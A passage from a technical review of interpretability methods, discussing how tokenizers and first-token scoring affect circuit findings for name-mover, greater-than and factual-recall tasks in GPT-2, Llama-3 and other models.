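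Xu's results also can't separate the effect of a model family from that of a single training run, because each model is one trained checkpoint. In a companion paper, Xu found that retraining a small model from different random starting points changed which heads it used for induction. It is unknown whether the most important type of head would change too. The models also differ in training text and architecture, and their vocabularies may still differ outside the matched items.

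Averaging a head's output may affect some models more than others. Mueller and colleagues measured the distance between a circuit's behaviour and the full model's, where 0 is a perfect match and random circuits score about 0.7. When they used one of their methods to choose the IOI circuit with averages instead of counterfactual states, the distance rose from 0.03 to 0.29 in GPT-2, but only from 0.15 to 0.18 in Qwen. They tested every circuit with counterfactual states, which favours circuits chosen in the same way, but this does not explain why the distance rose so much more in GPT-2. Repeating Xu's ablations with states from matched counterfactual prompts would show how much of the difference between models depends on the averages.

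### Two results for GPT-2 Small

Xu also tested GPT-2 Small and, contrary to other results, concluded that it cannot do IOI. Its top-1 accuracy was 13%, and it preferred the right name on 57% of prompts, not far above guessing. Mueller and colleagues report 92% and 100% for the same model. Wang and colleagues found their IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, and the model also favoured the right name in the TransformerLens examples.

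A space at the end of the prompt might explain it. Mueller and colleagues' prompts end in "to", so the expected token is one like " Mary". Xu prints the template with a space after "to". If Xu's prompts also included that space, GPT-2's tokenizer would make it a separate token, and the name would normally follow as "Mary", without a leading space. A script that still looked up " Mary" would read the wrong logit.

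The evidence in the paper conflicts on whether the trailing space was there. Xu also prints a space at the end of the template for the years task, but the token positions given for that task leave no room for one. Pythia's tokenizer attaches spaces to the following word as GPT-2's does, yet Pythia scored 90.4% on the IOI prompts. A stray space might affect a larger model less, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation. Mueller and colleagues also used more names and more varied sentences, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap between 57% and 100%.

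The cause is still unknown, and it may not affect only GPT-2. Xu used the same template for all the models, so a formatting error could also have lowered OLMoE's top-1 accuracy. Anyone reusing the prompts can check for this by first printing the last prompt token and the expected answer token. Xu also suggests that models begin to solve IOI reliably at about a billion parameters, but Qwen-2.5 0.5B reaches 99% greedy accuracy.

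### What the filter leaves out

The filter removes more candidates when the tokenizers are less alike. In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) studied how models respond to a repeated token and needed strings that were one token in every model. The candidates were mostly frequent words from the Pile, a large text collection, with and without a leading space. Of 4,090 candidates, 3,471 were single tokens in all twelve models of the first comparison, and 3,355 were single tokens in all nineteen models of a wider group. Adding one model with a vocabulary of about 30,000 non-Latin tokens cut the set from 3,471 to 152.

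Vera Zúñiga proposes, among other remedies, finding the common strings separately for each pair of models. One unusual tokenizer would then no longer reduce the number of items in every comparison, but different pairs would be tested on different items.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked 497,583 first names from Florida voter records against 12 tokenizers. Only 4,052 of them (0.8%) were a single token in all twelve. That is plenty for a study that needs 42 or 166 English first names. The bigger problem is that these names are not a random sample.

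Common names and short names are more likely to have their own token, but large differences between demographic groups remain after adjusting for frequency and length. Among 7,469 of the more frequent names, 49.8% of those associated with men were one token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7% of those associated with women. The share was 47.2% for names associated with non-Hispanic white people and 17.6% for names associated with non-Hispanic Black people. A dataset restricted to one-token names will therefore contain too many names associated with white men unless the researcher balances it.

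One-token names may also lead to different internal states than names split into several tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei formed 200 pairs, each with a one-token name and a name of two or three tokens, matched on properties such as frequency, length, gender and race or ethnicity. They put the names into prompts about fellowships, hiring, medical assessment and lending, and measured at an intermediate layer how strongly the model favoured adjectives such as "excellent" or "worried". The one-token and split names differed systematically in all eight demographic groups. They do not attribute this to tokenization alone, because they could not observe how often or in what contexts each name appeared in the training data.

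Their experiment gives a reason not to assume that a circuit found with Mary and John also handles Marianne, but it did not test IOI, so it doesn't show that a model would use another circuit for split names. Induction heads are a likely place to look for a difference. Once the model has written " Mari", a head that finds an earlier " Mari" and copies what followed can supply "anne" without identifying who received the bag. In Xu's table, ablating these heads changed accuracy by at most 3 points, but one-token names have no later part for these heads to copy.

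A researcher could test this by running the same templates with matched one-token and split names and scoring both sets with the full answer margin. If the same heads matter for both kinds of name, the filter is only a convenience, at least for the model tested. Otherwise, results from filtered prompts apply only to names with their own token.

### Multiple-choice letters

Another way to get one-token answers is to list the options in the prompt and have the model reply with a letter. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues includes simple questions of this kind, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four colours labelled A to D. One letter can represent an answer of any length, so no name or number has to be left out.

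The model must then match its answer to the right letter, which is a separate skill. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, first asked their Llama, OLMo and Qwen models to name the colour directly. Every model scored 100%, but some did badly when they had to give the letter. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 Small scored the right letter above the other three on 30% of the colour questions, when guessing would give 25%. A study that switched from names to letters would therefore have to drop GPT-2 Small, the model in which Wang and colleagues found the original IOI circuit.

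The choice of letters can also create differences between models. When Mueller and colleagues replaced A to D with random letters such as E, Z, F and L, greedy accuracy on the colour questions fell from 100% to 52% for Qwen and from 100% to 70% for Gemma, but only from 92% to 90% for Llama. With the digits 1 to 4 as labels, all three scored at least 94%. A finding by Wiegreffe and colleagues may explain the drops. Some larger models first gave high scores to A, B, C and D even when the prompt used other letters, and switched to the right ones only in later layers.

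Patching experiments with answer letters also tend to find the step that selects the letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues put the correct option under A in one prompt and under B in another, then copied the state at the last position from one run to the other, layer by layer. In OLMo 7B Instruct, layer 24 had the main effect, both on a task that only required copying a colour and on HellaSwag, which tests choosing plausible endings for short texts. These tasks require very different knowledge, so the layer probably selects the letter after the model has identified the correct option.

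Mueller and colleagues separate the letter from the option's position by changing both in the counterfactual prompt. Suppose the right answer is D, the fourth option, in the original prompt, and F, the third option, in the counterfactual prompt. A patch that carries the position should make the model answer C, the third letter in the original prompt, and a patch that carries the letter should make it answer F. On the easier half of a school science test, patching the position at the best layers produced the predicted answer in 88% of cases in Gemma and 84% in Llama. Patching the letter did so in 94% and 99% of cases, respectively.

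This design makes experiments on letters much easier to interpret, but neither variable describes how the model found the right option, which is the whole task in IOI. If a prompt listed Mary as A and John as B, the answer would be one token for any pair of names, but the last position would have to produce a letter instead of copying a name. A researcher who found different heads for Marianne in this format than for Mary in the original one could not tell whether the split name or the new format caused the difference without also testing Mary with letters.

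## The greater-than task in GPT-2 and Llama-3

Comparing one target with one distractor doesn't suit tasks with many right answers. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies one such task in GPT-2 Small. The prompt "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" stops partway through the second year, and any ending from 42 to 99 is valid.

GPT-2's tokenizer splits most years in the 1700s into "17" and the last two digits, so these years would share their first token if the model had to answer with the whole year. Hanna and colleagues avoid this by putting the "17" in the prompt, so the model only has to predict the second token.

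They score that prediction by comparing two sets of tokens. Let $s$ be the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ the probability of the two-digit token $y$. The probability difference is

$$D=\sum_{y>s}p_y-\sum_{y\le s}p_y$$

The probability difference ranges from −1 to 1. GPT-2 Small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts. A model that always answered 99 would score a perfect 1, so Hanna and colleagues also measure cutoff sharpness, $p_{s+1}-p_{s-1}$, to check whether the probabilities jump at the start year $s$. GPT-2 Small averaged 0.060 on this measure.

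Let $V$ be the first sum in $D$ and $I$ the second. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) points out that some probability goes to tokens that aren't numbers, so $V$ and $I$ can add up to less than 1. If a patch moved half of the probability of every year to other words, $D$ would halve, although valid years would be as likely relative to invalid ones as before. $\log V-\log I$ would not change. This difference extends the answer margin to sets, and at a single position the softmax denominator cancels as usual. However, it doesn't show how much probability moved to other words, so researchers who use it should also report $V+I$.

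### The circuit in GPT-2

Hanna and colleagues found the circuit with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's effect along a chosen route through the model and leaves its other effects unchanged. The counterfactual prompt replaces the last two digits of the start year with 01. A component that normally promotes years after 1741 will then promote years after 1701, including many that are wrong for the original prompt.

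The circuit has seven attention heads, in layers 5 to 9, and the last four MLP layers. The heads attend from the end of the prompt to the "41" of the start year and carry that information forward. The last three MLPs raise the scores of later years, and the one before them acts mainly through them. The ten most important neurons in layer 10 together roughly compute "greater than", though no single neuron does.

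Hanna and colleagues gave the circuit the original prompts and the rest of the model the counterfactual prompts. $D$ was 0.727, close to the full model's 0.817. When they swapped the inputs, $D$ fell to −0.366.

The task has to leave out some years. GPT-2's tokenizer always makes 1700 a single token, for example, so "00" never follows "17" in the model's training data. With similar exclusions, the task also works for other models whose tokenizers split years after the century. Xu's three models all scored about 99.6% on it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) still uses the same template and the same two sets of endings.

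### The same prompts in Llama-3

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-2 Small was 100% accurate on these prompts and Llama-3-8B was 0.0% accurate. Llama-3 scored over 70% on both versions of the IOI task, so the failure is specific to the year prompts. The rest of the paper's greater-than experiments used only GPT-2.

Haklay and colleagues found that Llama-3 gave the true answer a low probability and produced whitespace instead. They attribute this to the tokenizer, which splits a four-digit year into three digits and one, so 1745 becomes "174" + "5". *IGC* (2025) reports that the Llama 3.1 tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left until only one or two remain, so a two-digit token always ends a number. The prompt ends in the token "17", and the model would have seen almost no examples in ordinary text of another digit following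 such a token. Haklay and colleagues did not test their explanation, but it is what one would expect from the tokenizer's rule.

Researchers on text generation call this the prompt boundary problem or, in *Are you going to finish that?* (2026), the partial token problem. Let $\tau$ be the tokenizer, $x$ the text of the prompt and $a$ the text of the answer. A researcher can safely tokenize the two separately only if

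$$\tau(x+a)=\tau(x)+\tau(a)$$

where the plus sign joins texts or token sequences. For GPT-2, both sides end in "17" + "45". For Llama-3, the left side ends in "174" + "5" and the right side in "17" + "45". Words have the same problem. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2 misspelling the last word when the prompt is "Hello, worl".

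Changing the answer metric does not fix this. Teacher forcing "45" after "17" would measure a probability that Llama-3 had almost no training examples to learn from, and an answer margin between 45 and 32 would subtract two such probabilities. Since the model predicts that the number has ended, $V$ and $I$ are probably both tiny, which puts $D$ near zero. The logarithm of their ratio could still be large and might even favour the valid years, but it would describe how Llama-3 behaves on a token sequence that does not occur in ordinary text.

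The 0.0% is therefore not evidence that Llama-3 cannot compare years. The failure probably doesn't extend to the whole Llama family, because Llama-2 splits numbers into single digits, according to *Benford's Curse* (2025). The failure may well affect OpenAI's recent open models, though. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that these models, like newer Llama versions, have a token for every number of up to three digits.

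### Changing the prompt

The problem has to be fixed in the prompt, and most fixes also change the task. The simplest is to end the prompt after "to the year", before the second year. The model must then choose the century too, so 1802 becomes a valid answer. Hanna and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 as a side experiment. Among the 100 most likely next tokens, which held 95% of the probability, 94% of the probability went to valid continuations. But they counted "17" as valid after a start year of 1741, even though GPT-2 could still have gone on to write 1732. The test at that position mostly checks the century and barely tests the comparison that the circuit performs.

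Another option is to end Llama-3's prompt with the first three digits of the year, as in "to the year 174". The prompt then ends where Llama-3 splits the year, each answer is one token, and the valid endings are 2 to 9. However, the prompt now includes the decade, so the model only has to compare final digits. The same prompt would also end in the wrong place for GPT-2, which splits 1745 after "17".

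Token healing keeps the original question. It removes the prompt's last token and allows only next tokens that begin with the removed text. With Llama-3, the prompt would lose "17", and the model could continue with "17" or any of the tokens from "170" to "179". *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* treats healing as a heuristic and argues that the proper solution is conditioning on the prompt's characters, whatever tokens spell them. *SuperBPE* (2025) notes that a token cannot cross the prompt boundary if the tokenizer always splits the text there before forming tokens. In Llama-3, this protects a prompt that ends just before a number, but generally not one that ends inside a number.

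Researchers could also use shorter numbers, such as two-digit prices, which are single tokens in Llama-3, but rewording the prompts may change the circuit. When Hanna and colleagues changed the sentence to say that something started in one year and ended in another, the original circuit recovered 98.8% of GPT-2's performance. It recovered 88.9% for a price range but only 67.8% for a list of increasing years, where they had to add another MLP and two more heads to reach 90.3%. A researcher who writes new prompts for Llama-3 should therefore run GPT-2 on them as well, wherever its tokenizer allows. Otherwise a difference between the two circuits could come from the prompts.

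The same counterfactual prompt also changes a different year token in each model. Replacing 1741 with 1701 changes GPT-2's second year token from "41" to "01", but in Llama-3 it changes the first token from "174" to "170" and leaves the final "1" unchanged. A patching map could then show the effect at a different position even if both models compared the years in the same way. This matters for position-aware methods like that of Haklay and colleagues. Their hand-made version of the task treats the first two and last two digits of the start year as separate parts, but Llama-3 has no token boundary between them.

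### How five tokenizers split small numbers

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) lists the tokens that five model families use for small numbers. In the table, a vertical bar separates tokens and an underscore stands for a space marker.

| Model | 9 | 15 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 9 | 15 | 100 |
| Gemma-2 | 9 | 1 \| 5 | 1 \| 0 \| 0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 9 | 1 \| 5 | 1 \| 0 \| 0 |
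| Mistral | _ \| 9 | _ \| 1 \| 5 | _ \| 1 \| 0 \| 0 |
| Phi-3.5 | _ \| 9 | _ \| 1 \| 5 | _ \| 1 \| 0 \| 0 |

In the Mistral and Phi rows, every number begins with the same token, a space marker. If the model has to produce that token, a first-token proxy compares the space marker with itself, so the logit difference is zero for any two numbers.

Cacioli appears to have tokenized each number on its own, and the result can differ inside a sentence, as it does for Qwen2.5. The table shows no space marker, but *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) finds that Qwen2.5 keeps a separate space token before a run of digits within a sentence. Token counts in the same paper suggest that two Claude models do too. *IGC* reports that Llama 3.1's number tokens contain only digits, so the space before a number must be in another token there too.

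Mistral and Phi probably mark an isolated number with the same marker they use for an ordinary space. If so, they would split a number within a sentence the same way as an isolated one. Cacioli's list does not confirm this, or show how Gemma splits a number within a sentence. Tokenizing a whole sentence with each model would answer both questions.

The original greater-than prompt avoids the problem of a separate space token because the answer's remaining digits directly follow "17". The problem arises when the number comes after a word, as in "to the year 1745". Qwen2.5 merges a space into a following word but keeps it separate before digits, so the probability of the space token there mainly reflects whether the model is about to write a numeral. A patch that made the model write "seventeen" instead of "17" would change this probability, but a patch that changed the answer from 1745 to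 1732 might not.

The remedy is to end the prompt with the space and start scoring at the first digit. GPT-2 prompts, however, have to end without the space, because GPT-2's tokenizer attaches the space to what follows. A trailing space would create a boundary problem like the one that may have affected Xu's IOI prompts.

### Scoring the endings one digit at a time

Models that split numbers into single digits can use the original prompt, since the tokens of "17" followed by those of "45" are the tokens of "1745". But the ending is two tokens long, and computing $D$ requires a probability for each complete ending.

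Let $q(d)$ be the probability that the first digit after "17" is $d$, and $r(e\mid d)$ the probability that $e$ comes next. The ending $de$ has probability $q(d)\,r(e\mid d)$. With a start year of 1741, every ending that begins with 5 to 9 is valid and every ending that begins with 0 to 3 is invalid, whatever the second digit. If a second digit always follows, its probabilities add up to 1 and drop out of those terms. Only the endings that begin with 4 remain undecided:

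$$V=\sum_{d=5}^{9}q(d)+q(4)\sum_{e=2}^{9}r(e\mid 4)$$

$$I=\sum_{d=0}^{3}q(d)+q(4)\,\big[r(0\mid 4)+r(1\mid 4)\big]$$

So one extra pass, with "4" forced after the prompt, gives the exact sums over all hundred endings. If the patch only touches prompt positions, that pass alone is enough, because the position before the "4" still gives every $q(d)$.

The sums are exact only if the model always writes a second digit. If it might stop at 175, $q(5)$ includes the probability of stopping there, and removing it requires a forced pass for each first digit. If the model might write 17,450 instead of 1745, endings with a third digit after the 17 would also have to be excluded. Neither case should be common after "to the year", but both are easy to check for on a few prompts.

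A first-digit proxy requires a rule for handling the 4. In the following example, which uses invented probabilities, a patch changes only the digit after the 4.

| | Original | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| First digit 5 to 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First digit 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| First digit 0 to 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After "4", digits 2 to 9 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| After "4", digits 0 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Exact $D$ | 0.77 | 0.21 |
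| First-digit proxy, ignoring 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The patch removes most of the model's preference for valid years, but the proxy does not change. Counting 4 as valid would give 0.85 in both runs, and counting it as invalid would give 0.05 in both.

The size of the loss depends on the start year. Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2's probabilities are highest for the first 15 to 20 years after the start year and then drop. If a one-digit model spread its probability evenly over such a span after 1741, 40% to 53% of it would fall on the years 1742 to 1749, whose first predicted digit, 4, doesn't show whether they come after 1741. For a start year of 1748, this would be true only of 1749, which would hold 5% to 7%. A first-digit proxy would therefore be least reliable for start years early in a decade, and an average over many start years would hide this. The proxy can't measure cutoff sharpness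 for any start year that doesn't end in 0 or 9, because the two endings being compared have the same first digit. For 1741, these endings are 42 and 40.

Some evidence also suggests that one-digit models don't work out every digit of an answer before producing the first. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) trained simple classifiers to read each digit of three-digit sums from a model's internal states. While Gemma and Mistral were producing the first digit, the classifiers identified the last digit with an accuracy below 0.24 in every layer, but did notably better on the middle digit. In Llama-3, which produces all three digits as one token, accuracy was high for every digit. These results may not carry over to years, because the task was addition and a classifier shows only that information is present. The second digit of an ending is also just one step ahead, like the middle digit of a sum.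 Still, the state at the "17" may not yet contain the complete comparison.

The usual counterfactual tests that second step poorly. With a one-digit tokenizer, 1741 and 1701 differ only in the third digit, so patching the position of the final "1" carries over no difference in the digit itself. A counterfactual start year of 1748 would change the final digit and keep the decade. The endings 42 to 48 would then be valid for the original prompt but not for the counterfactual one, and a researcher would see most of the difference between the prompts only in the digit after "4".

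The same calculation works for Llama-3 if the prompt ends just before the second year. The tokens "175" to "179" are valid, "170" to "173" are invalid, and "174" is undecided until one forced pass gives the final digit. Llama-3 may also give some probability to other centuries, which lowers $V$ and $I$ compared with a model that already has "17" in its prompt. To correct $D$ for this, we can divide both by the total probability of the ten tokens from "170" to "179". The total cancels in $\log V-\log I$, so that measure needs no correction. Either measure would then compare Llama-3 and the one-digit models on how strongly they favor later years, given that the year begins with 17.

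## Factual recall scored by the first token of the answer

Factual recall is the task of completing a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with the right fact, here "Seattle". Unlike in the greater-than task, each prompt has one right answer, but that answer can be a name of any length. Researchers often score the task by the probability or logit the model assigns to one token immediately after the prompt. If the name has several tokens, this score is a first-token proxy for the whole name.

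### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a counterfactual prompt. Meng and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

1. Run the prompt and store the internal states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, here "Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject and will probably answer wrongly.
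3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one stored state at one layer and position.
4. Subtract the right answer's probability in step 2 from its probability in step 3. The result is the state's indirect effect.

*Recall and Regurgitation in GPT2* works through the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The probability of "Paris" is about 0.93 without noise and about 0.1 with noise on "Eiffel". A state that fully restored the original probability would therefore have an indirect effect of about 0.83.

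Meng and colleagues averaged their results across 1,000 facts. Noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes its last token. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

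### What the trace and the editing tests score

Meng and colleagues describe the quantity they trace as the probability of emitting the object, their term for the right answer. But they define the model's output as a distribution over the next token, so their formula fully defines that probability only when the object is a single token.

Their choice of facts seems to avoid the problem. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, follow the same procedure and describe its filter, which keeps a fact in the trace only if the first token the model produces matches the whole answer. This removes every multi-token answer, so the probability of the first token is also the probability of the answer. The first token becomes a proxy only when a researcher uses the formula without the filter.

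The editing tests in Meng and colleagues' paper compare the probabilities of a false object and the true one, whereas the trace measures only the probability of the true answer. The tests use their method, ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model states a false fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. Meng and colleagues report how often the false object is more probable than the true one, and the average difference between the two probabilities. If an intervention raised both probabilities by 10 percentage points, the trace would record an effect of 10 points, but the average difference in the editing test would not change.

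Park and Jo score answers in three ways in one paper. When they trace, they score only the first token of the answer. When they edit an ordinary language model, they use teacher forcing to raise the probability of every token of the new answer. To judge whether the edit worked, they let the model generate text and check whether the new answer appears in it.

### The case for the first token

The first-token proxy needs one forward pass per patch and no distractor, while the full answer margin needs two passes. The proxy also scores the token that often determines the rest of the answer. For example, if a tokenizer split "Seattle" into "Sea" and "ttle", a model completing the Space Needle prompt would give "ttle" a very high probability after "Sea".

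This argument can be made exact. If an answer's later tokens together have a probability of at least $q$, then

$$\log P(a_1\mid x)+\log q\;\le\; S(a)\;\le\;\log P(a_1\mid x)$$

If the remaining answer tokens have probability $q=0.95$ given the first, the sequence log-probability is within about 0.05 of the first token's log-probability. If the same is true of the distractor, the answer margin is also within about 0.05 of the first-token logit difference. This error is small compared with typical differences of several points, but both probabilities have to stay this high in the patched run as well as in the unpatched ones.

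Another advantage is that a researcher can split a logit exactly into contributions from the model's components. The final residual stream at a position is the sum of the input vector $h_0$, the MLP outputs $m_\ell$ and the attention head outputs $a_{\ell j}$. Let $u_t$ be the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of token $t$, and $s$ the scale of the final normalization in that run. Apart from a constant,

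$$z_t=\frac{1}{s}\Big(u_t\cdot h_0+\sum_\ell u_t\cdot m_\ell+\sum_{\ell,j}u_t\cdot a_{\ell j}\Big)$$

A sequence log-probability cannot be split exactly in this way, because it also contains the logarithm of the softmax denominator at every answer position. But the formula works at any single position, including a later one where two answers first differ, so it gives no reason to prefer the first token when the answers share it. The formula also covers only components at the position being read. The MLPs that Meng and colleagues identified act at the subject's last token, and their output reaches the end of the prompt through attention, so they do not appear in the sum.

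In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) used a next-token score to find attention heads that carry a task, such as giving a word's opposite. They took each head's average output on prompts with correct examples and inserted it into prompts whose example answers were shuffled. They measured the head's effect as the rise in the next-token probability of the right answer, which treats every answer as a single token. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they summed the average outputs of the ten strongest heads into what they call a function vector. Adding this vector to prompts without any examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

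Todd and colleagues also tested complete answers. They put words into ordinary sentences, let GPT-J write five tokens and searched the text for the right answer. With the opening 'The word "x", means', adding the vector for opposites raised the success rate from 1.5% to 55.2%, and the method worked on the other five tasks too. So heads chosen by a next-token score can help a model produce whole answers. This is good evidence that the proxy is useful for finding components, but weaker evidence about the effect of a patch at one position. The vector was added again at every token the model wrote, so the later tokens did not have to depend on the first intervention.

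### New York, New Delhi and New Zealand

Scoring the first token works best when each plausible answer starts with a different token and that token nearly determines the rest. "New York", "New Delhi" and "New Zealand" share a first token if the tokenizer splits them after "New". The probability of "New" is then the combined probability of all three answers and any other text that starts with that word.

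If two of these names are the target and distractor, the first-token logit difference is zero, for the same reason as with Marina and Marcus. The proxy can also fail when the first tokens differ. Suppose the original prompt asks for the capital of India and the counterfactual prompt asks for the capital of France. The target is "New Delhi" and the distractor is "Paris", which is one token. A researcher copies the last layer's state at the last prompt position from the original run into the counterfactual run. The probabilities are invented.

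| | Original | Counterfactual | Patched | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "New" | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Probability of "Delhi" after "New" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| First-token logit difference | 4.50 | −4.50 | 4.50 | 1.00 |
| Answer margin | 4.45 | −7.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Probability of "New Delhi" | 0.855 | 0.0005 | 0.045 | 0.05 |

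As with Marina and Marcus, a patch after the last layer affects only the next token, so it fully restores "New" but has no effect on "Delhi". The model then predicts the token after "New" from a prompt that is still about France. If "York" has a probability of 0.6 there, the patched model will most likely output "New York".

The patch restores the answer completely as measured by the first-token logit difference. Scoring at the point where the answers diverge gives the same result, since "New" and "Paris" differ at the first token. The answer margin reflects part of the problem, but it is still positive because "New Delhi" remains more likely than "Paris". The probability of the whole target shows that the model has not recovered the answer, so a researcher who uses the margin should report this probability as well.

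Scoring only the first token could distort a causal trace when the answer has several tokens. Restoring the last layer's state at the end of the prompt always fully restores the first-token score. But if the answer is "New Delhi", later layers can read a restored state at the subject's position while predicting "Delhi" as well as "New". The first-token score would then overstate the importance of the end of the prompt, relative to the subject, for the complete answer.

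First-token scoring works even less well for answers that begin with "The", such as "The Hague" or "The Beatles". Many continuations of a sentence begin with "The", so its probability may be almost the same with and without noise on the subject. Causal tracing then has almost no effect to attribute to the model's states. *But is it really in Rome* points out that causal tracing won't show layers holding factual knowledge if the single output token is not itself a fact.

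Normalization makes such cases harder to notice because dividing by a small gap inflates minor changes, as it did for "Mar". For this reason, Park and Jo removed facts whose answer had a probability below 0.1 from one of their normalized comparisons. That rule would not remove "The" if the model gave it a probability of 0.6 in one run and 0.58 in the other, so the size of the gap is a better test. The simplest fix for these answers is to put "The" at the end of the prompt and score what follows.

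### How often answers can collide

Two different one-token answers can't begin with the same token, so a collision requires at least one longer answer. Park and Jo counted the tokens in the target answers of CounterFact, the set of false facts that Meng and colleagues built for their editing tests, and KAMEL, a set of facts from Wikidata. The counts below are for Llama-3's tokenizer.

| Tokens in the answer | CounterFact | KAMEL |
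|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,534 | 8,686 |
| 2 | 343 | 11,912 |
| 3 | 0 | 11,072 |
| 4 or more | 0 | 21,617 |

Only 1.6% of CounterFact targets have more than one token, compared with 84% in KAMEL. If the true objects in CounterFact are split into several tokens about as often as the false ones, at most about 3% of its pairs of true and false objects could share a first token. A first-token score that works on CounterFact has therefore hardly been tested on names that span several tokens.

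Length alone does not give the number of collisions. A name of four tokens causes no confusion if no other candidate starts the same way. To count collisions, a researcher can take all the answers to one type of question and group them by first token. If $N$ answers fall into groups of sizes $n_1, n_2, \dots$, the chance that two different answers drawn at random share a first token is

$$C=\frac{\sum_g n_g(n_g-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

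CounterFact has about 60 objects for each type of question. If four of 60 began with "New" and all the others had unique first tokens, $C$ would be 12/3,540, so a logit difference with a random distractor would be exactly zero 0.3% of the time. But four of the 60 answers, or 6.7%, would share their first token with another answer, and the probability of "New" would be ambiguous for all four. Researchers who use the proxy can compute and report both percentages from the tokenizer and the list of answers, without running the model.

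### Longer answers in masked diffusion models

Park and Jo also show what a study can miss when it traces only one-token answers. They compared ordinary language models with masked diffusion models, which start with a row of blank positions called masks and fill them in over several steps. To trace a diffusion model, they added eight masks after the prompt and measured the first answer token's probability at the first mask. The same filter limited answers to one token, so this score covered the whole answer.

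In the traces of both kinds of model, the strongest early effect came from MLPs in the early and middle layers at the subject's last token, although it was weaker in the diffusion models. Park and Jo then edited facts from KAMEL, using 200 facts for each answer length. The table gives the share of edits after which the model wrote the complete new answer. LLaDA and Dream are the diffusion models.

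| Model | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| LLaDA | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Dream | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The models have similar results on one-token answers, but the diffusion models fail on about two-thirds or more of the edits with four-token answers. Between 60% and 74% of LLaDA's failures on longer answers had at least one correct token in the correct position.

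Park and Jo traced the failures to predictions the model makes after filling in part of the answer. They took cases in which LLaDA's top prediction was right at every masked position, then inserted the correct first token. In 33% to 53% of these cases, depending on the answer's length, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong. They had optimized the edit only for a completely masked answer. Including partly filled answers in the optimization raised LLaDA's success rate on four-token answers from 0.27 to 0.73.

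These experiments show that, at least in this kind of model, the rest of an answer can be wrong even when its first token is correct. Because they changed weights, they do not measure how often a first-token score is wrong about the effect of an activation patch. They also limit what can be concluded from the traces, since the filter removed the answers on which the two kinds of model differ most. A direct test would trace the KAMEL facts in each model and compare first-token effects with effects on the full answer.

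The argument that the answer is determined at the first position is also weaker for diffusion models. By default, Park and Jo's models start by filling in the position with the most confident prediction, which may not be the first token of a name.

### Two metrics on the same token

The choice of metric can change the result of a trace even when answers have a single token. Zhang and Nanda repeated the factual-recall experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They patched MLP outputs at every token position, five neighbouring layers at a time. They then summed the effects over all layers and divided the total at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens.

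| Counterfactual run | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompt | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise on the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With matched prompts, the last subject token looks more than four times as important as the middle subject tokens by probability, but only slightly more important by logit difference. With noise, the two metrics rank them in opposite orders. Meng and colleagues used noise and measured probability.

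The uneven way probability rises with logit difference may explain much of this. If the target starts 4 logits behind the only other candidate, a patch that adds 4 logits has twice the effect of one that adds 2 when measured by logit difference, but almost five times the effect when measured by probability. Measuring by probability would likewise make weak effects at the middle tokens look smaller.

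Zhang and Nanda found that two other choices affect how sharply the effect peaks in the middle layers. In GPT-2 XL, noise gave a peak 2 to 5 times as high as matched prompts did. Patching neighbouring layers together gave a higher peak than patching them one at a time and summing the effects. In the original setting of noise and probability, the joint peak was 1.40 times as high for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

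A test of the first-token proxy has to vary only whether the later answer tokens are counted. If first-token probability is compared with the full answer margin, a difference could come from the later tokens or from the change to a logarithmic scale. Comparing the first-token logit difference with the full answer margin on the same patches isolates the effect of the later tokens.

### When the model knows few of the answers

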